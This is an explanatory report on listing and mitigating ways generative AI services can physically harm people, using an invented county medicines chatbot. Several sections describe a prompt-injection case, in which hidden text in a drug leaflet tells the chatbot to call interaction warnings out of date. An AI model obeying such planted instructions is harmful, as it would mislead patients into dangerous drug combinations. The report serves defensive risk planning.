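# Human safety risks of generative AI systems: listing the faults, outages, attacks and misuse that could hurt people, and planning mitigations

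## What it means to list and plan for harm from generative AI

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, sound or computer code in response to a request. When an organisation offers such a system to patients or the public, it can go wrong in ways that hurt people. Harm planning means listing those ways before launch, ranking them, and deciding what to do about each. The deployer, which is the organisation that puts the system into use, usually writes the plan. The developer, which trained the underlying model, is often a different company, so the people writing the plan may never have seen how the model was made.

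In an invented example, a county health department offers residents a chatbot for questions about medicines. A woman tells it that her father takes warfarin, a blood thinner, and asks whether he can have ibuprofen for his back. The correct answer is no, not without asking his doctor or pharmacist, because taking the two drugs together raises the risk of serious bleeding. He could still end up bleeding for several quite different reasons.

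The chatbot may wrongly reply that a low dose is fine. This is a fault, which means wrong, missing or harmful output when the system is running, is used as intended and is not under attack. The department closed its evening phone line when the chatbot opened, so if the page doesn't load, the daughter has nobody to ask and her father takes the tablets. The failure to load is an outage, a period when the system, or a function people rely on, is unavailable, too slow to use, or withdrawn.

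Suppose instead that someone has hidden text in a drug-information page the chatbot consults, instructing it to describe interaction warnings as out of date. This is called prompt injection. The model follows instructions hidden in material it reads, as if its operator or user had given them. Prompt injection is one form of attack, which is a deliberate act against a system, its data or its connections that makes the system behave in ways its operator did not intend.

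Misuse includes both malicious and inappropriate use. Malicious use means using the system to cause harm, which can happen without tampering. For example, someone who wants to hurt the father could use a correct warning as instructions for doing so. Inappropriate use means using the system for a purpose or person it is not fit for, even without ill will. Suppose the father took both drugs yesterday and now feels faint. His daughter relies on an information service in an emergency, and while she reads an accurate reply about which painkillers to avoid, nobody calls an ambulance.

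The chatbot gave a wrong answer in only two of these five stories. A department that spent its whole safety budget on accuracy would not have addressed the other three.

### Harm, hazard and risk

Harm here means death, injury, illness or serious psychological harm to a person, whether or not that person uses the system. Lost money, copied text and leaked data count only where they lead to one of these. A leaked chat log belongs on the list if it shows a violent man where his former partner collects her prescriptions, but not if it only embarrasses the organization using the system. Official definitions tend to be wider. *Mitigating AI Risk*, a set of guidelines from the US Department of Homeland Security, uses a definition of safety that includes property and the environment as well as life and health.

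Calling something harmful also presumes a baseline that it makes worse, as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) notes in a footnote to its guidance on generative AI, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), or AI 600-1. The baseline matters most for outages. If the phone line has gone since a chatbot was introduced, an outage leaves residents worse off than they were before the chatbot existed.

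A hazard is a state of the system or its use that can lead to harm. "Ibuprofen is fine" on the daughter's screen is a hazard, and the bleed is the harm. The bleed happens only if she believes the message, he swallows the tablets and no pharmacist objects at the till, and somebody could prevent it at each of these steps.

Risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be, which is close to NIST's definition. A list of harms without these estimates gives planners no basis for deciding which to address first. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for the US Congress, reviewed 17 official assessments of AI risk to critical infrastructure such as water and power. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), none measured both likelihood and magnitude, so no agency had fully matched its mitigations to its risks. The agencies had only 90 days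 and incomplete instructions, which partly explains these gaps.

A mitigation is a measure that makes a harm less likely or less severe, and residual risk is what remains once the mitigations work as tested. Suppose the chatbot wrongly approves a dangerous pair of drugs in 20 of 1,000 test questions. The department adds a conventional database check that looks up every pair before the reply goes out, repeats the test, and finds 2 wrong approvals. The residual risk from that fault is this rate of 2 in 1,000 combined with the severity of a bleed. The rate is reliable only if the test questions resemble real ones. If residents misspell drug names and the testers did not, the true rate is higher. The department records this in a risk register, a table that lists each risk with its rating, mitigations, owner and status.

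### What sets a generative model apart

Conventional software follows rules that a programmer wrote, whereas a generative model learns patterns from examples. As Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain in the *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the science by more than 100 experts, training adjusts the strength of a vast number of internal connections whenever the model makes mistakes, until its output fits the data better. The language model behind a chatbot learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, and writes its reply by predicting one token after another. No programmer writes a rule that warfarin and ibuprofen should not be taken together, so nobody can look up whether the model contains it. Bengio and colleagues report that even developers often cannot anticipate specific failures or show that they will not occur.

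Four properties of these models matter for safety.

Generative AI systems accept open-ended input. A tester can work through the full range of weights and ages that a dosage calculator accepts, but not everything a user might type into a chatbot, such as slang, half a question, three questions at once, or a brand name from another country. This also makes dangerous requests hard to filter. Many systems restrict certain prompts, but NIST warns that less explicit or novel wordings may still draw out harmful recommendations.

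A model's output varies between runs. At each step the model assigns probabilities to many possible next tokens, and the software around it commonly picks among the likely ones with some randomness. The daughter and her brother can therefore type the same words and get different advice. One correct reply in testing proves little, so a tester has to ask the same thing many times to estimate a failure rate.

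Errors also read as fluently as correct answers, so a reader may not notice that an answer about warfarin, for example, is wrong. NIST calls this confabulation and describes it as a natural result of how the models are designed. A model that reproduces the statistical patterns of its training data will produce plausible sentences whether or not they are true, and it may support them with made-up reasoning or citations. Bengio and colleagues cite one study in which models gave potentially harmful answers to 19% of medical questions. They also report that fabrications have generally become rarer, and the figure applies only to the models and questions tested, so it is not an estimate for a chatbot launched today. It does show that models can pass medical exams, as the leading ones do, and still give dangerous advice.

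Finally, many deployers depend on a few suppliers. According to Bengio and colleagues, training a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so most organisations rent or adapt an existing one. NIST describes these models as potential "bottlenecks" and single points of failure, because a flaw in one passes to everything built on it. The health department might buy a second chatbot as a spare and find that it runs on the same model as the first, so one fault could disable both. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one event disables several safeguards or suppliers that were counted as separate.

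### Why the five causes stay apart

Different professions deal with different causes of harm. Functional safety developed around machinery and control systems, and its engineers study faults by asking how equipment can fail dangerously even when everyone does their job properly. Service continuity specialists assume outages will happen and plan for the hours that follow. Security specialists assume an opponent who studies the defences and adapts, which suits attacks and, to a lesser extent, malicious use. Product safety specialists deal with inappropriate use, and design for people who stand on chairs or give children tablets meant for adults.

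Habits suited to planning for faults do not transfer well to attacks. Testers can estimate how often a fault occurs from a good sample of ordinary questions. But an attacker looks for one input that makes the system fail and then uses it every time, so a failure rate of 2 in 1,000 on ordinary questions does not show that the system is safe from attack.

The remedies also differ. The department has its database check for the fault. It needs a fallback for the outage, meaning a person, process or simpler system that takes over, which could be the old phone line. To guard against the hidden text, it can limit which pages the chatbot reads. To help the daughter whose father is already faint, it can have the chatbot show the emergency number whenever someone mentions bleeding or collapse. The poisoner is the hardest case because the warning about ibuprofen is public and every honest caller needs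 it, so refusing to answer would endanger many people while protecting very few.

A mitigation for one cause of harm can make another worse. For example, switching off a chatbot is a sensible response to a serious fault, but it also creates an outage.

Causes can also combine in a single event. Suppose someone floods the chatbot with automated requests until it stops responding. The daughter experiences an outage, but an attack caused it. A workable rule is to file the event under the cause that came first and name any other cause in the same row of the register, so the flood goes under attack, with outage noted beside it. Security staff are then responsible for the entry, and the department still plans a phone line as well as a traffic filter. Keeping one row per event also avoids counting the same bleed twice in the ranking. If nobody yet knows why the chatbot is down, staff can file the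 event under outage and move it once they find the cause in the logs.

Under these definitions, a wrong answer induced by an attacker is an attack, not a fault, even if it looks like one. Others classify such cases differently. Bengio and colleagues describe prompt injection in a box within their discussion of reliability, as a deliberate way of making a system fail. The distinction matters to deployers because a database check that catches accidental errors may not stop someone from repeatedly poisoning a page the system reads.

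### How official schemes divide the ground

Three official schemes sort the risks of AI. The Homeland Security guidelines were for operators of critical infrastructure, the *International AI Safety Report* is for policymakers, and AI 600-1 is for organisations in any sector. The table shows roughly where each of the five causes fits in these schemes.

| Cause | DHS, 2024 | Bengio and colleagues, 2026 | NIST AI 600-1, 2024 |
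|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | Failures in design and implementation | Malfunctions (reliability) | Mainly confabulation |
| Outage | Named when an attacker interrupts service | No heading of its own | Not one of the 12 risks |
| Attack | Attacks targeting AI systems | Split between reliability and cyberattacks | Information security |
| Malicious use | Attacks using AI | Malicious use | Several, including weapons information and abusive content |
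| Inappropriate use | Over-reliance, under design failures | Partly under human autonomy, a systemic risk | Human-AI configuration |

The guidelines that DHS (2024) announced in April of that year with its cybersecurity agency, CISA, divide AI risks into three clear categories, which are attacks using AI, attacks on AI systems, and failures in AI design and implementation. As defined in SecurityWeek's *CISA Rolls Out New Guidelines to Mitigate AI Risks*, all three concern damage to infrastructure or its operations, so one man bleeding after bad advice would hardly count. Outages don't fit the categories well either. *Security Snippets*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, lists attacks that interrupt service under attacks on AI, and supply-chain weaknesses and poor maintenance under design failures. An outage caused by a supplier retiring a model on schedule fits neither category. Most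 AI in these sectors was also predictive, not generative, when the guidelines came out, according to Industrial Cyber's *US DHS delivers safety and security guidelines to secure critical infrastructure*.

It is doubtful whether the April guidelines still stand, because Executive Order 14110, which prompted them, was revoked in January 2025. CISA's *Partner AI Publications* omits them and lists a later Homeland Security framework, but this is weak evidence because the page is undated and still lists the revoked order. According to Miliard's *DHS intros framework for AI safety and security, in healthcare and elsewhere*, the later framework, from November 2024, kept the same three areas of concern and extended to health care. As of February 2026, the department had still not fixed its instructions for assessing AI risk, and GAO gives March 2027 as the expected date for the fix. A deployer can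 use the three categories but should cite the guidelines as history, not as current policy.

The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio and colleagues, divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks (those that come from widespread use of AI across society). Its eight headings under these categories range from cyberattacks to effects on the labour market, and none is outages. The report concentrates on risks at the frontier of AI capability, so a chatbot that fails to load is outside its scope. It also leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, which the 2025 edition covered. It does discuss people's tendency to trust automated output without enough scrutiny, but as a threat to human autonomy across society rather than a danger to one person who relies on a chatbot when she should call an ambulance.

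NIST's list is the most detailed and the hardest to use for classifying harms. Its 12 risks overlap because some are named after an outcome, some after an object and some after a source. The bad answer about warfarin could go under confabulation (the text was false), human-AI configuration (the daughter trusted it too much) or value chain and component integration (the error came from a supplier's model). NIST offers one way to group the 12 into malfunction, misuse and systemic risks, but it places human-AI configuration under "misuse by humans (or malicious use)", which puts the daughter's excessive trust in the same group as deliberate poisoning.

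AI 600-1 addresses outages, but loss of service is not one of its 12 risks. It mentions availability under information security, as something a cyberattack may compromise. Its suggested actions include testing fallback arrangements, which may include manual processing, and asking suppliers for commitments on response times and support. However, the fallback action is tagged "information integrity", a category about false and misleading content.

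NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* still lists AI 600-1 as a current document, but NIST is revising the parent framework of 2023. The notice on NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2023) attributes part of the revision to a July 2025 White House plan, which told the agency to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change. NIST has used "misinformation" to cover false content that a model produces by accident, including false medical advice, so deployers who rely on that wording should check the new text when it appears.

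Dependence on a few suppliers of generative AI makes outages worse, since a single failure can stop many services in the same hour, perhaps including the backup. Outages therefore fit NIST's scope, which is risks that generative AI creates or makes worse, although there is a fair case for leaving them out because computer outages long predate the technology. A department that bases its register on any of the three schemes should add outages before filling in the rest.

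## Describing the system, its uses and the people it can affect

A "medicines chatbot" could be a page that displays text from leaflets or a program that reads patients' records and orders repeat prescriptions, and the two could hurt people in very different ways. A deployer therefore starts by writing a description of the system, detailed enough for someone outside the project to understand what happens in ordinary use.

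The description begins with what the system is for and what it is not for, so that staff can recognise inappropriate use. It then gives the exact model and version, because test results for one version may not hold for the next. California state agencies record these details in the California Department of Technology's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Risk Assessment* (2025), a form for any generative AI they buy or build. They also name the vendor, the licence tier and any features they plan to switch off.

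Then the writer lists the data the system uses and the tools it can operate. A tool here is any action the model can take beyond writing text, such as a search, a phone transfer or a payment. A model with no tools can mislead people, but a wrong answer from one that can order prescriptions can also lead directly to a wrong delivery.

The description also records who acts on the output and how soon. A supervisor has time to catch an error if a clerk reads each draft the next morning, but when a worried relative acts within minutes, only a safeguard that works before the reply appears will help. Suppliers need an entry too, because any of them can change or stop part of the system.

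The last entry describes what people would do without the system. California's form has one box for the process staff follow now and another for what the AI will replace. Australian agencies have to go further under the Digital Transformation Agency's *Guidance for the artificial intelligence impact assessment tool* (2025). They state the problem without mentioning AI, then outline other ways to solve it, which may be "cheaper, safer or more reliable". Before closing its evening phone line, a county that did this would have had to write down that the line already answered these questions.

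### The county's chatbot in full

| Entry | The county's answer |
|---|---|
| Purpose | General questions about medicines, such as side effects, interactions and missed doses. Not for emergencies, diagnosis or changing a prescribed dose |
| Users | Anyone who opens the county's website, with no login or age check |
| Model | A hosted language model, meaning one that runs on a supplier's computers. The county records its name and dated version |
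| Data | About 1,800 leaflets and guidance pages from sources a county pharmacist has approved, copied afresh each week |
| Tools | Searching that document store, and transferring a person to the county's nurse line |
| Who acts, and how soon | The resident or a relative, often within minutes. No member of staff sees the reply first |
| Suppliers | The model's developer, the firm that built the chat software, the leaflets' publishers and the phone company |
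| Volume | 200,000 conversations a year, or about 550 a day |
| Without it | The nurse line from 8 a.m. to 6 p.m. No county service in the evening |

The volume matters because it determines how many people a given failure rate affects. If one conversation in a hundred concerns a dangerous pair of drugs, that makes 2,000 a year, and a chatbot that wrongly approves 20 in every 1,000 of them would send 40 dangerous replies a year.

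To show how the listed parts act on each other, the county also traces control paths, through which a person or program changes what happens next, and feedback paths, which return information about the result.

The main control path starts with the pharmacist, who approves the sources. Each week the software copies their documents into the store. When the daughter types her question about warfarin and ibuprofen, the software searches the store and sends the passages it finds to the hosted model, together with her question and the county's standing instructions. The model returns a reply, which the software displays. The daughter tells her father what it says, and he either takes the tablets or doesn't. The developer can alter this path from outside by changing or retiring the model. The software can also end it early by transferring the daughter to a nurse, if she asks for one or the model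 flags her question as urgent. After 6 p.m. the transfer goes to a recorded message.

The county gets much less information back about the effects of the chatbot's answers. The daughter can mark a reply as unhelpful, but she would do so only if she suspected an error. The pharmacist reads 200 transcripts a week, about one in twenty. Nurses can report odd advice that callers repeat to them. The hospital has no way to report back. If the father arrives there with a bleed, his doctors may never hear of the chatbot, and the county's records will show that a resident asked a question, got a clear answer and didn't complain.

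Tracing the paths also shows that the pharmacist approves each source only once, and that nobody rereads a leaflet when the weekly copy replaces it. If an attacker hid text in a later edition, that text would enter the store as approved material.

### Who can get hurt

The father who bleeds never uses the chatbot himself, so a list of users would leave him out. The county therefore starts from each kind of reply and works out who it could physically affect. These people include children whose parents ask about a dose, a baby whose breastfeeding mother asks about a painkiller, and anyone a user wants to poison. The woman whose former partner could use a leaked chat log to find her also belongs on the list.

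The service can also hurt people who never chat with it. If the chatbot transfers a hundred anxious residents to the nurse line on a winter morning, people who phoned the line directly wait longer. Residents who can't use a website lost the evening phone line and gained nothing in exchange. The list of affected people also includes staff, because the pharmacist who reads transcripts will sometimes read about suicide attempts.

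The Digital Transformation Agency suggests holding a workshop with a varied team to identify people affected indirectly, and warns that assessors may lack the life experience to recognise some risks. For this chatbot, a home carer and someone who takes ten medicines a day would probably add more to the workshop than another manager. The county then notes beside each group anything that makes harm more likely or more severe, such as kidney disease, pregnancy or poor English.

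### Screening with California's form

Screening uses a short set of questions to decide how much analysis a system gets. Staff don't have time to study a grammar checker as closely as a medicines chatbot, and a good screen frees them for the systems that need closer study. For low-risk office tools, the California Department of Technology's *New SIMM 150 GenAI Risk Assessment EZ Forms* (2025) introduced a shorter form with pre-filled categories. However, a system wrongly placed in the lowest risk tier gets almost no further scrutiny.

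California's main form is SIMM 5305-F, named for its place in the Statewide Information Management Manual. The August 2025 version appears to be current. The California Department of Technology's *SIMM Changes* (2026) lists no revision to it in February, and the department's June 2026 notice, *New Statewide Integrated Technology IT Shared Services (SITeS) Contract Process*, still requires it from state bodies under the governor when they buy through certain shared contracts. The notice only encourages local governments to assess risk in their own way, but the county can still use the form.

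Its scale has three parts, each with low, moderate and high levels:

- Impact follows FIPS 199, a federal standard for rating computer systems. Assessors judge the damage if information leaked, if someone altered or destroyed it, or if the service stopped.
- Data type runs from public information up to confidential or personal data, which rates high.
- Use runs from tools such as grammar correction (low), through chatbots for the public (moderate), to systems that inform safety decisions (high).

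The highest level in any part becomes the rating for the whole system. The county's security officer might rate impact as moderate, since an outage would leave evening callers without help. This type of chatbot is also listed among the moderate uses. But residents enter their names, illnesses and prescriptions, and the form lists medical information about individuals under high, so the chatbot is rated high overall.

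For a purchase under the shared contracts, if the rating is high, the agency must consult the state's technology department and wait for its review. If the rating is moderate, the agency submits the form, and officials may then ask for a consultation. If the rating is low, the agency submits the form and goes ahead with the purchase.

Moderate and high systems also need the form's second part, which has 20 mandatory safeguards. Most concern data, security and ownership, but the county's chatbot fails two that directly affect safety. One requires people to verify the output, which the form defines as reviewing it before anyone uses it. At two minutes a conversation, this would take about 18 hours of staff time a day, and residents would have to wait for their answers. The form's sample safeguards include a set of validated answers to common questions, which might satisfy the state for those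 questions but not for others.

The chatbot also fails the rule that the agency must be able to provide the same level of service without disruption if the system breaks down or gives inaccurate results. The county can't do this because it closed the evening line. Meeting the rule is a matter for outage planning, but filling in the form revealed the problem before launch.

### What the form catches and misses

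The chatbot's top-tier rating came from privacy and depended little on the father's safety. Suppose the county makes the software delete personal details and answer only general questions, such as whether people on warfarin can take ibuprofen. The data would no longer rate high, even though a wrong answer would be as dangerous as before. The system might still rate high as one that informs safety decisions, but the form's examples of these are water treatment ratios and the loads a bridge can bear. Assessors would disagree about whether a drug dose is similar enough to rate high or should be rated moderate.

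Assessors could also wrongly rate some systems low risk and never reach the second part of the form. Suppose a clerk uses a translation tool to put a public dosing leaflet into Spanish. The leaflet contains no personal data, and the form lists translation tools among its low-risk examples. If the tool leaves "once" untranslated in "take once daily", a Spanish reader may read it as "eleven". A careful assessor would choose moderate, because readers act on the leaflet and no expert has checked it, but a hurried one could choose low.

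The form covers attacks and outages best. It has separate impact ratings for tampering and loss of service, and its sample safeguards include testing with hostile prompts and keeping outside text separate from what users type. It covers faults properly only in the second part, where owners explain how they will find and correct false output. The scale that decides which owners reach that part doesn't measure how badly a wrong answer could injure someone. FIPS 199 itself counts loss of life as a severe effect, but the form's question about leaks refers to impact on "the organization", and its three impact questions leave out accidental errors by the model.

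Coverage of inappropriate use is scattered. One question covers effects on minors, and the sample safeguards address over-reliance and failures to pass someone to a human. Malicious use is barely covered. The system must not take part in fraud or impersonation, but no question covers a resident who uses a correct answer to harm someone else. Two of the three sample risks specific to public-facing tools concern legal liability.

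### The Australian and US federal tests

Australia's tool brings human harm in earlier. A use is in scope if its "use, misuse or failure" could do more than insignificant harm, or if the public might deal with the AI without human review, so the chatbot qualifies twice over. An assessor then rates eight risks by likelihood and consequence. They are:

- reduced access to services
- unfair discrimination
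- stereotyping
- harm to people, organisations or the environment
- privacy
- security of the data
- security of the system
- damage to the government's reputation

Assessors must consider system failure and malicious use, and pick the higher rating when unsure. As in California, the highest individual rating becomes the overall rating. If every risk is low, the agency may skip the full assessment. Otherwise, it must complete the assessment, narrow the system until all the risks are low, or drop the project.

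The guidance on severity is the weak point. Its examples never mention injury or death. "Major" harm to the public means significant harm with distress and possibly lasting damage, while "severe" means widespread harm across broad segments of the public. A fatal bleed is as severe as harm can be for the man who suffers it, but it isn't widespread. The same row also covers bankruptcies and lost biodiversity, which gives an assessor little help in rating his death. The chatbot would probably still be rated at least medium and get the full assessment.

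US federal agencies classify an AI use as "high-impact" if the AI's output is a principal basis for decisions or actions that significantly affect, among other things, human health and safety. Having a human in the loop does not by itself exempt a system. Some uses, including patient diagnosis and treatment, are presumed to be high-impact unless an official documents why a particular system is not.

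The test does not bind a county, and it would be hard to apply to the chatbot. The daughter relies on the reply, so it is the principal basis for what she does. But an official could argue that her decision is a private one rather than the agency's, and that the chatbot only provides information. The test also fits outages poorly because it depends on output, and a chatbot that fails to load produces none.

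An agency's duties for a system labelled high-impact include testing it before launch, monitoring it, building in fail-safes and providing a way to appeal. Agencies had until April 2026 to comply or stop using the system. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes mixed results among the 28 agencies it contacted. Veterans Affairs filled in the required entries for 90 deployed uses, including tools that help review colonoscopies, and retired or pulled back four others. The Department of Energy relabelled two office assistants as not high-impact, which released them from the requirements. The new labels may well be correct, since an office assistant is seldom the principal basis for a decision about anyone's health, but relabelling can also let an agency that is short of time meet its deadline.

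The county can cover most of these gaps by adding its own question before any form: could a wrong, missing or late output, or a correct one in the wrong hands, contribute to someone's death, injury, illness or serious psychological harm? If so, the system gets a full analysis whatever its tier. The chatbot and the tool that translates dosing leaflets would both get one. Someone outside the project team should sign the answer, because answering "no" saves the team weeks of work.

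## Building the list of ways people could be hurt

With the description finished, the county can start filling in its risk register. Each entry names a cause, the hazard it leads to, the person harmed, and the harm. For example, the model overlooks a warning in a leaflet (cause), so the chatbot tells a relative that ibuprofen is safe with warfarin (hazard), and a man on warfarin (person harmed) has a serious bleed (harm). A pharmacist can write test questions from this entry, and a nurse can see which callers are at risk. "Hallucination" alone is not an entry because it doesn't specify all four parts.

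People who brainstorm hazards without a method tend to list whatever they last read about in the news. Safety engineers have several methods for getting a team to consider other hazards, but each method tends to miss certain kinds.

### Starting from the parts

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a team works out how each part of a system, or each step of a process, could fail. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) describes the usual order of work. The team picks a high-risk process, brings in people from different jobs and draws a flowchart. For each step, the team lists the possible failures with their causes and effects before scoring them.

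Each failure in the chatbot's weekly job of copying drug leaflets becomes the cause in a register entry. If the job doesn't run, the chatbot keeps quoting a leaflet that its publisher has withdrawn. If it stops halfway, some drugs have no leaflet at all. If it strips out tables, the lower dose for people with kidney disease may disappear.

FMEA can only cover failures that the team thinks of, and two studies have compared teams' lists with real incidents. Shebl and colleagues had two hospital teams analyse how wards prescribe, give and monitor two antibiotics. They then compared the teams' lists with 22 incidents involving the same drugs that staff had reported over three years. The teams had foreseen the type of failure in 13 of them. Seven of the other nine were missed doses.

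Gilmore and Rowbottom (2021), in *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment*, ran a similar check on lung radiotherapy at a British cancer centre. A team of seven spent about 30 staff hours and listed 36 failures. The list did not account for 13 of the 38 incidents reported over two years. Of those 13, six were delays, three were problems with appointment times, and two were cases where staff had not taken a required image.

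Together, the two exercises missed 22 incidents, and in 18 of those something didn't happen or happened at the wrong time. The samples are small and include only what staff chose to report. Still, these teams seem to have thought more about actions done badly than about actions not done, and a county team with the same habit would overlook outages.

A hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a method from the process industries, gives the team a prompt for such cases. As *Complying with ISO 26262 and ISO/SAE 21434*, a paper on connected cars, describes it, the team divides the system into sections and uses guide words to find departures from what should happen in each. For the chatbot, one section is the flow of leaflet passages from the document store to the model:

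- **No:** the search finds nothing, and the model answers from its training alone.
- **More:** passages about eight drugs arrive, and the model loses the one warning that matters.
- **Part of:** a passage breaks off just before "do not take with".
- **Other than:** the search returns the leaflet for a drug with a similar name.
- **Late:** the passages take a minute to arrive, and the daughter gives up and guesses.

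The HAZOP guide words "no" and "late" point to the failures that the hospital teams missed. Neither study tried HAZOP, though, so it is a guess that the words would have helped.

### Starting from the harm

People can also get hurt when every part of a system works properly. A team can look for such cases using systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which builds on the work of the engineer Nancy Leveson and starts from the losses the team wants to prevent. According to *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026), Leveson's view is that most accidents in complex, software-heavy systems begin with unsafe interactions between components that are each working as designed.

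Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, set out four steps:

1. List the losses and the hazards that could lead to them, then turn each hazard into a condition that the system must meet.
2. Draw the control structure, meaning who or what controls what, and what information comes back.
3. Take each control action and consider whether it would be dangerous if it were absent, incorrect, mistimed, out of order, prolonged or stopped early.
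4. Work out why each unsafe action might occur.

The county defines the losses as death, injury, illness and serious psychological harm. It drew the control structure when it described the system. The table shows the third and fourth steps for one action, "transfer the person to a nurse".

| Transfer | Cause | Hazard | Person harmed | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not done | Fault: the model doesn't treat "Dad's gone grey and wobbly" as urgent | His daughter keeps typing and calls nobody | A man with internal bleeding | Death or injury from late treatment |
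| Done wrongly | Fault: the model flags routine questions as urgent | Needless transfers fill the nurse line | Someone who phoned the line directly | Illness that worsens during the wait |
| Done wrongly | Outage: the nurse line has closed, so the transfer reaches a recording | A parent stays on the line, expecting a nurse | A child who has swallowed tablets | Untreated poisoning |
| Too late | Fault: the model asks five follow-up questions first | The caller spends several minutes answering them | A woman with a severe allergic reaction | Death or brain injury |
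| Out of order | Fault: the software starts the transfer before it shows the emergency number | The caller queues for a nurse instead of dialling 911 | A man who has taken an overdose | Death or organ damage |
| Stopped too soon | Outage: the call drops after the chat window has closed | The caller has neither a nurse nor the chatbot | A resident thinking of suicide | Self-inflicted injury or death |

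In the row about the recording, nothing has broken. The software transfers the call as its builders intended, the nurses keep their published hours, and the phone company plays the right message. An analyst using FMEA to check those three parts one at a time could pass all of them.

The fourth step often splits one row into several. The model might miss "grey and wobbly" because the phrase is vague, because the daughter wrote in Spanish, or because the county's standing instructions are to limit calls to the nurses. These causes need different remedies, so each gets its own row. Causes that share a remedy can share a row, which keeps the register short enough to read.

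STPA seems to help analysts identify delay as a hazard early. *A prospective hazard analysis of real‐time adaptive helical tomotherapy*, which applies STPA to a radiotherapy technique, lists delayed treatment among its hazards from the start. This is only one example, and it doesn't compare STPA with FMEA on the same system.

There is even less evidence from machine learning. Hong and colleagues reviewed earlier studies in which researchers applied FMEA and STPA to systems with learned components. The studies suggest that the methods find a wider range of hazards but take more time and paperwork than most software projects allow, and that many developers lack the training to use them well. Outside fields such as self-driving cars, most of the studies discuss how the methods might be applied without testing them in practice. A county that uses STPA on a chatbot is relying mainly on the method's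 record in other industries.

### Adding attackers and checking against catalogues

Unlike these methods, threat modelling starts with people who might want to cause trouble. The team lists who they are, what each of them can access, what they could do with that access, and who would get hurt as a result.

A stranger can type into the chatbot's text box. Someone who breaks into a publisher's website can reach the document store through the weekly copy. An angry contractor may be able to edit the standing instructions. The list entry for the website break-in describes an intruder who hides text in a leaflet, which leads the chatbot to describe interaction warnings as out of date. A man on warfarin then takes ibuprofen and bleeds.

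The list should also include people who could cause harm without tampering with the system, such as a would-be poisoner who only needs it to answer a question correctly. The county files this entry under malicious use.

The team can then check its own list against a catalogue of risks. The largest is probably the MIT AI Risk Repository. Its first version, described in *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), collected 777 risks from 43 documents and sorted them into 7 domains and 23 subdomains. The collection has since grown to more than 1,700 risks, according to its *Repository Update* (2025). Rather than read them all, the team can go through the 23 subdomains in an afternoon and ask whether each could injure anyone in its own setting. It will cross out many, such as competition between AI developers.

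A team shouldn't borrow just one published list, because the 43 documents covered an average of only 7 of the 23 subdomains, and none covered more than 16. Only 24% mentioned over-reliance and unsafe use, the subdomain that includes depending on AI in a medical emergency, as the daughter does when her father feels faint. The catalogue itself has a subdomain for systems that perform unreliably but none for loss of service, so the county could use it and still overlook the risk that its page fails to load.

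### What public incidents add

Catalogues record what experts worry about. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) is the most useful source on what has actually happened. It draws on two public databases and covers every incident in them where generative AI was at fault, 499 in all. Two researchers coded each incident for the kind of harm, who suffered it and what went wrong. They could assign an incident up to two harms and any number of the 14 failure modes.

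| Stage where the failure arose | Total | Failure modes and how often the researchers coded each |
|---|---|---|
| Design | 112 | Problematic data collection and use (86), poor training data (25), resource demands (3) |
| Development and evaluation | 118 | Hallucination (56), failure to meet contextual norms, such as replying with gibberish (36), weakness against adversarial prompts (19), failed safety guardrails (13), failed common-sense reasoning (2) |
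| Release | 9 | Use that the developer did not anticipate (6), poor information about what the system can do (3) |
| Use | 301 | Malicious use (198), undisclosed or unwelcome use (80), improper use (23), contested use (7) |

The counts for the modes under "use" add up to 308, so 301 is probably the number of incidents, a few of which had two of these modes.

Most incidents harmed people who had not interacted with the system, such as the subject of a deepfake, and those harms mostly resulted from how someone else used it. Among people who did use the system, hallucination was the most common failure behind the harm. The father on warfarin fits neither pattern, since he never uses the chatbot but a hallucination could still injure him.

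The 198 do not establish that malicious use is the county's biggest danger. Li and colleagues count many things as harm, including copyright violations, election interference and job applications swamped by machine-written text. Only nine of their codings were for physical harm, including five for deaths and one for damage to property. Another 69 were for psychological harm, and 46 of these concerned sexualisation, often through fake pornographic images. Malicious use was the leading failure for images, video and audio, whereas hallucination was prevalent among systems that produce text, as the county's does.

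An earlier study of 639 incidents involving all kinds of AI found nearly the reverse pattern, with most harm falling on the direct user and most of it not malicious. Li and colleagues think generative AI accounts for the difference. That's plausible, but part of the difference may come from the method, because the earlier study used language models to classify incidents and Li's team classified them by hand.

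Reporting bias distorts any count drawn from the two incident databases, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. A faked video of a politician makes the news, but if a patient bleeds after following a chatbot's advice and his doctors never hear about the chatbot, no journalist will write about it and no database will include it. Companies have little reason to publish problems they find in testing, and employees who use AI against the rules tend to hide it. Both databases also define an incident as a single event, which leaves out harm that builds up over months, such as growing isolation in someone who talks mostly to a chatbot.

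None of the 14 failure modes is loss of service. The way incidents were selected may partly explain this, because a chatbot that never loads produces no output to blame. If the county built its register only from these incidents, it would include impersonation and invented facts but not an evening when the page is down and the phone line is closed. Incidents are more useful later, for testing a list the team has already made.

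### Letting a language model draft the list

A language model can draft a long hazard analysis in minutes, which is appealing for a county with one pharmacist. Several groups tested such drafts in 2025 and 2026.

In *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) gave four models the same diagram of an industrial process and had each carry out the whole HAZOP study alone. The worksheets scored above 86% for similarity to one prepared by experts, yet only 19% to 37% of their scenarios were valid. A busy reviewer who looked for familiar wording would probably have approved the worksheets. Most of the suggested safeguards were procedures for staff to follow.

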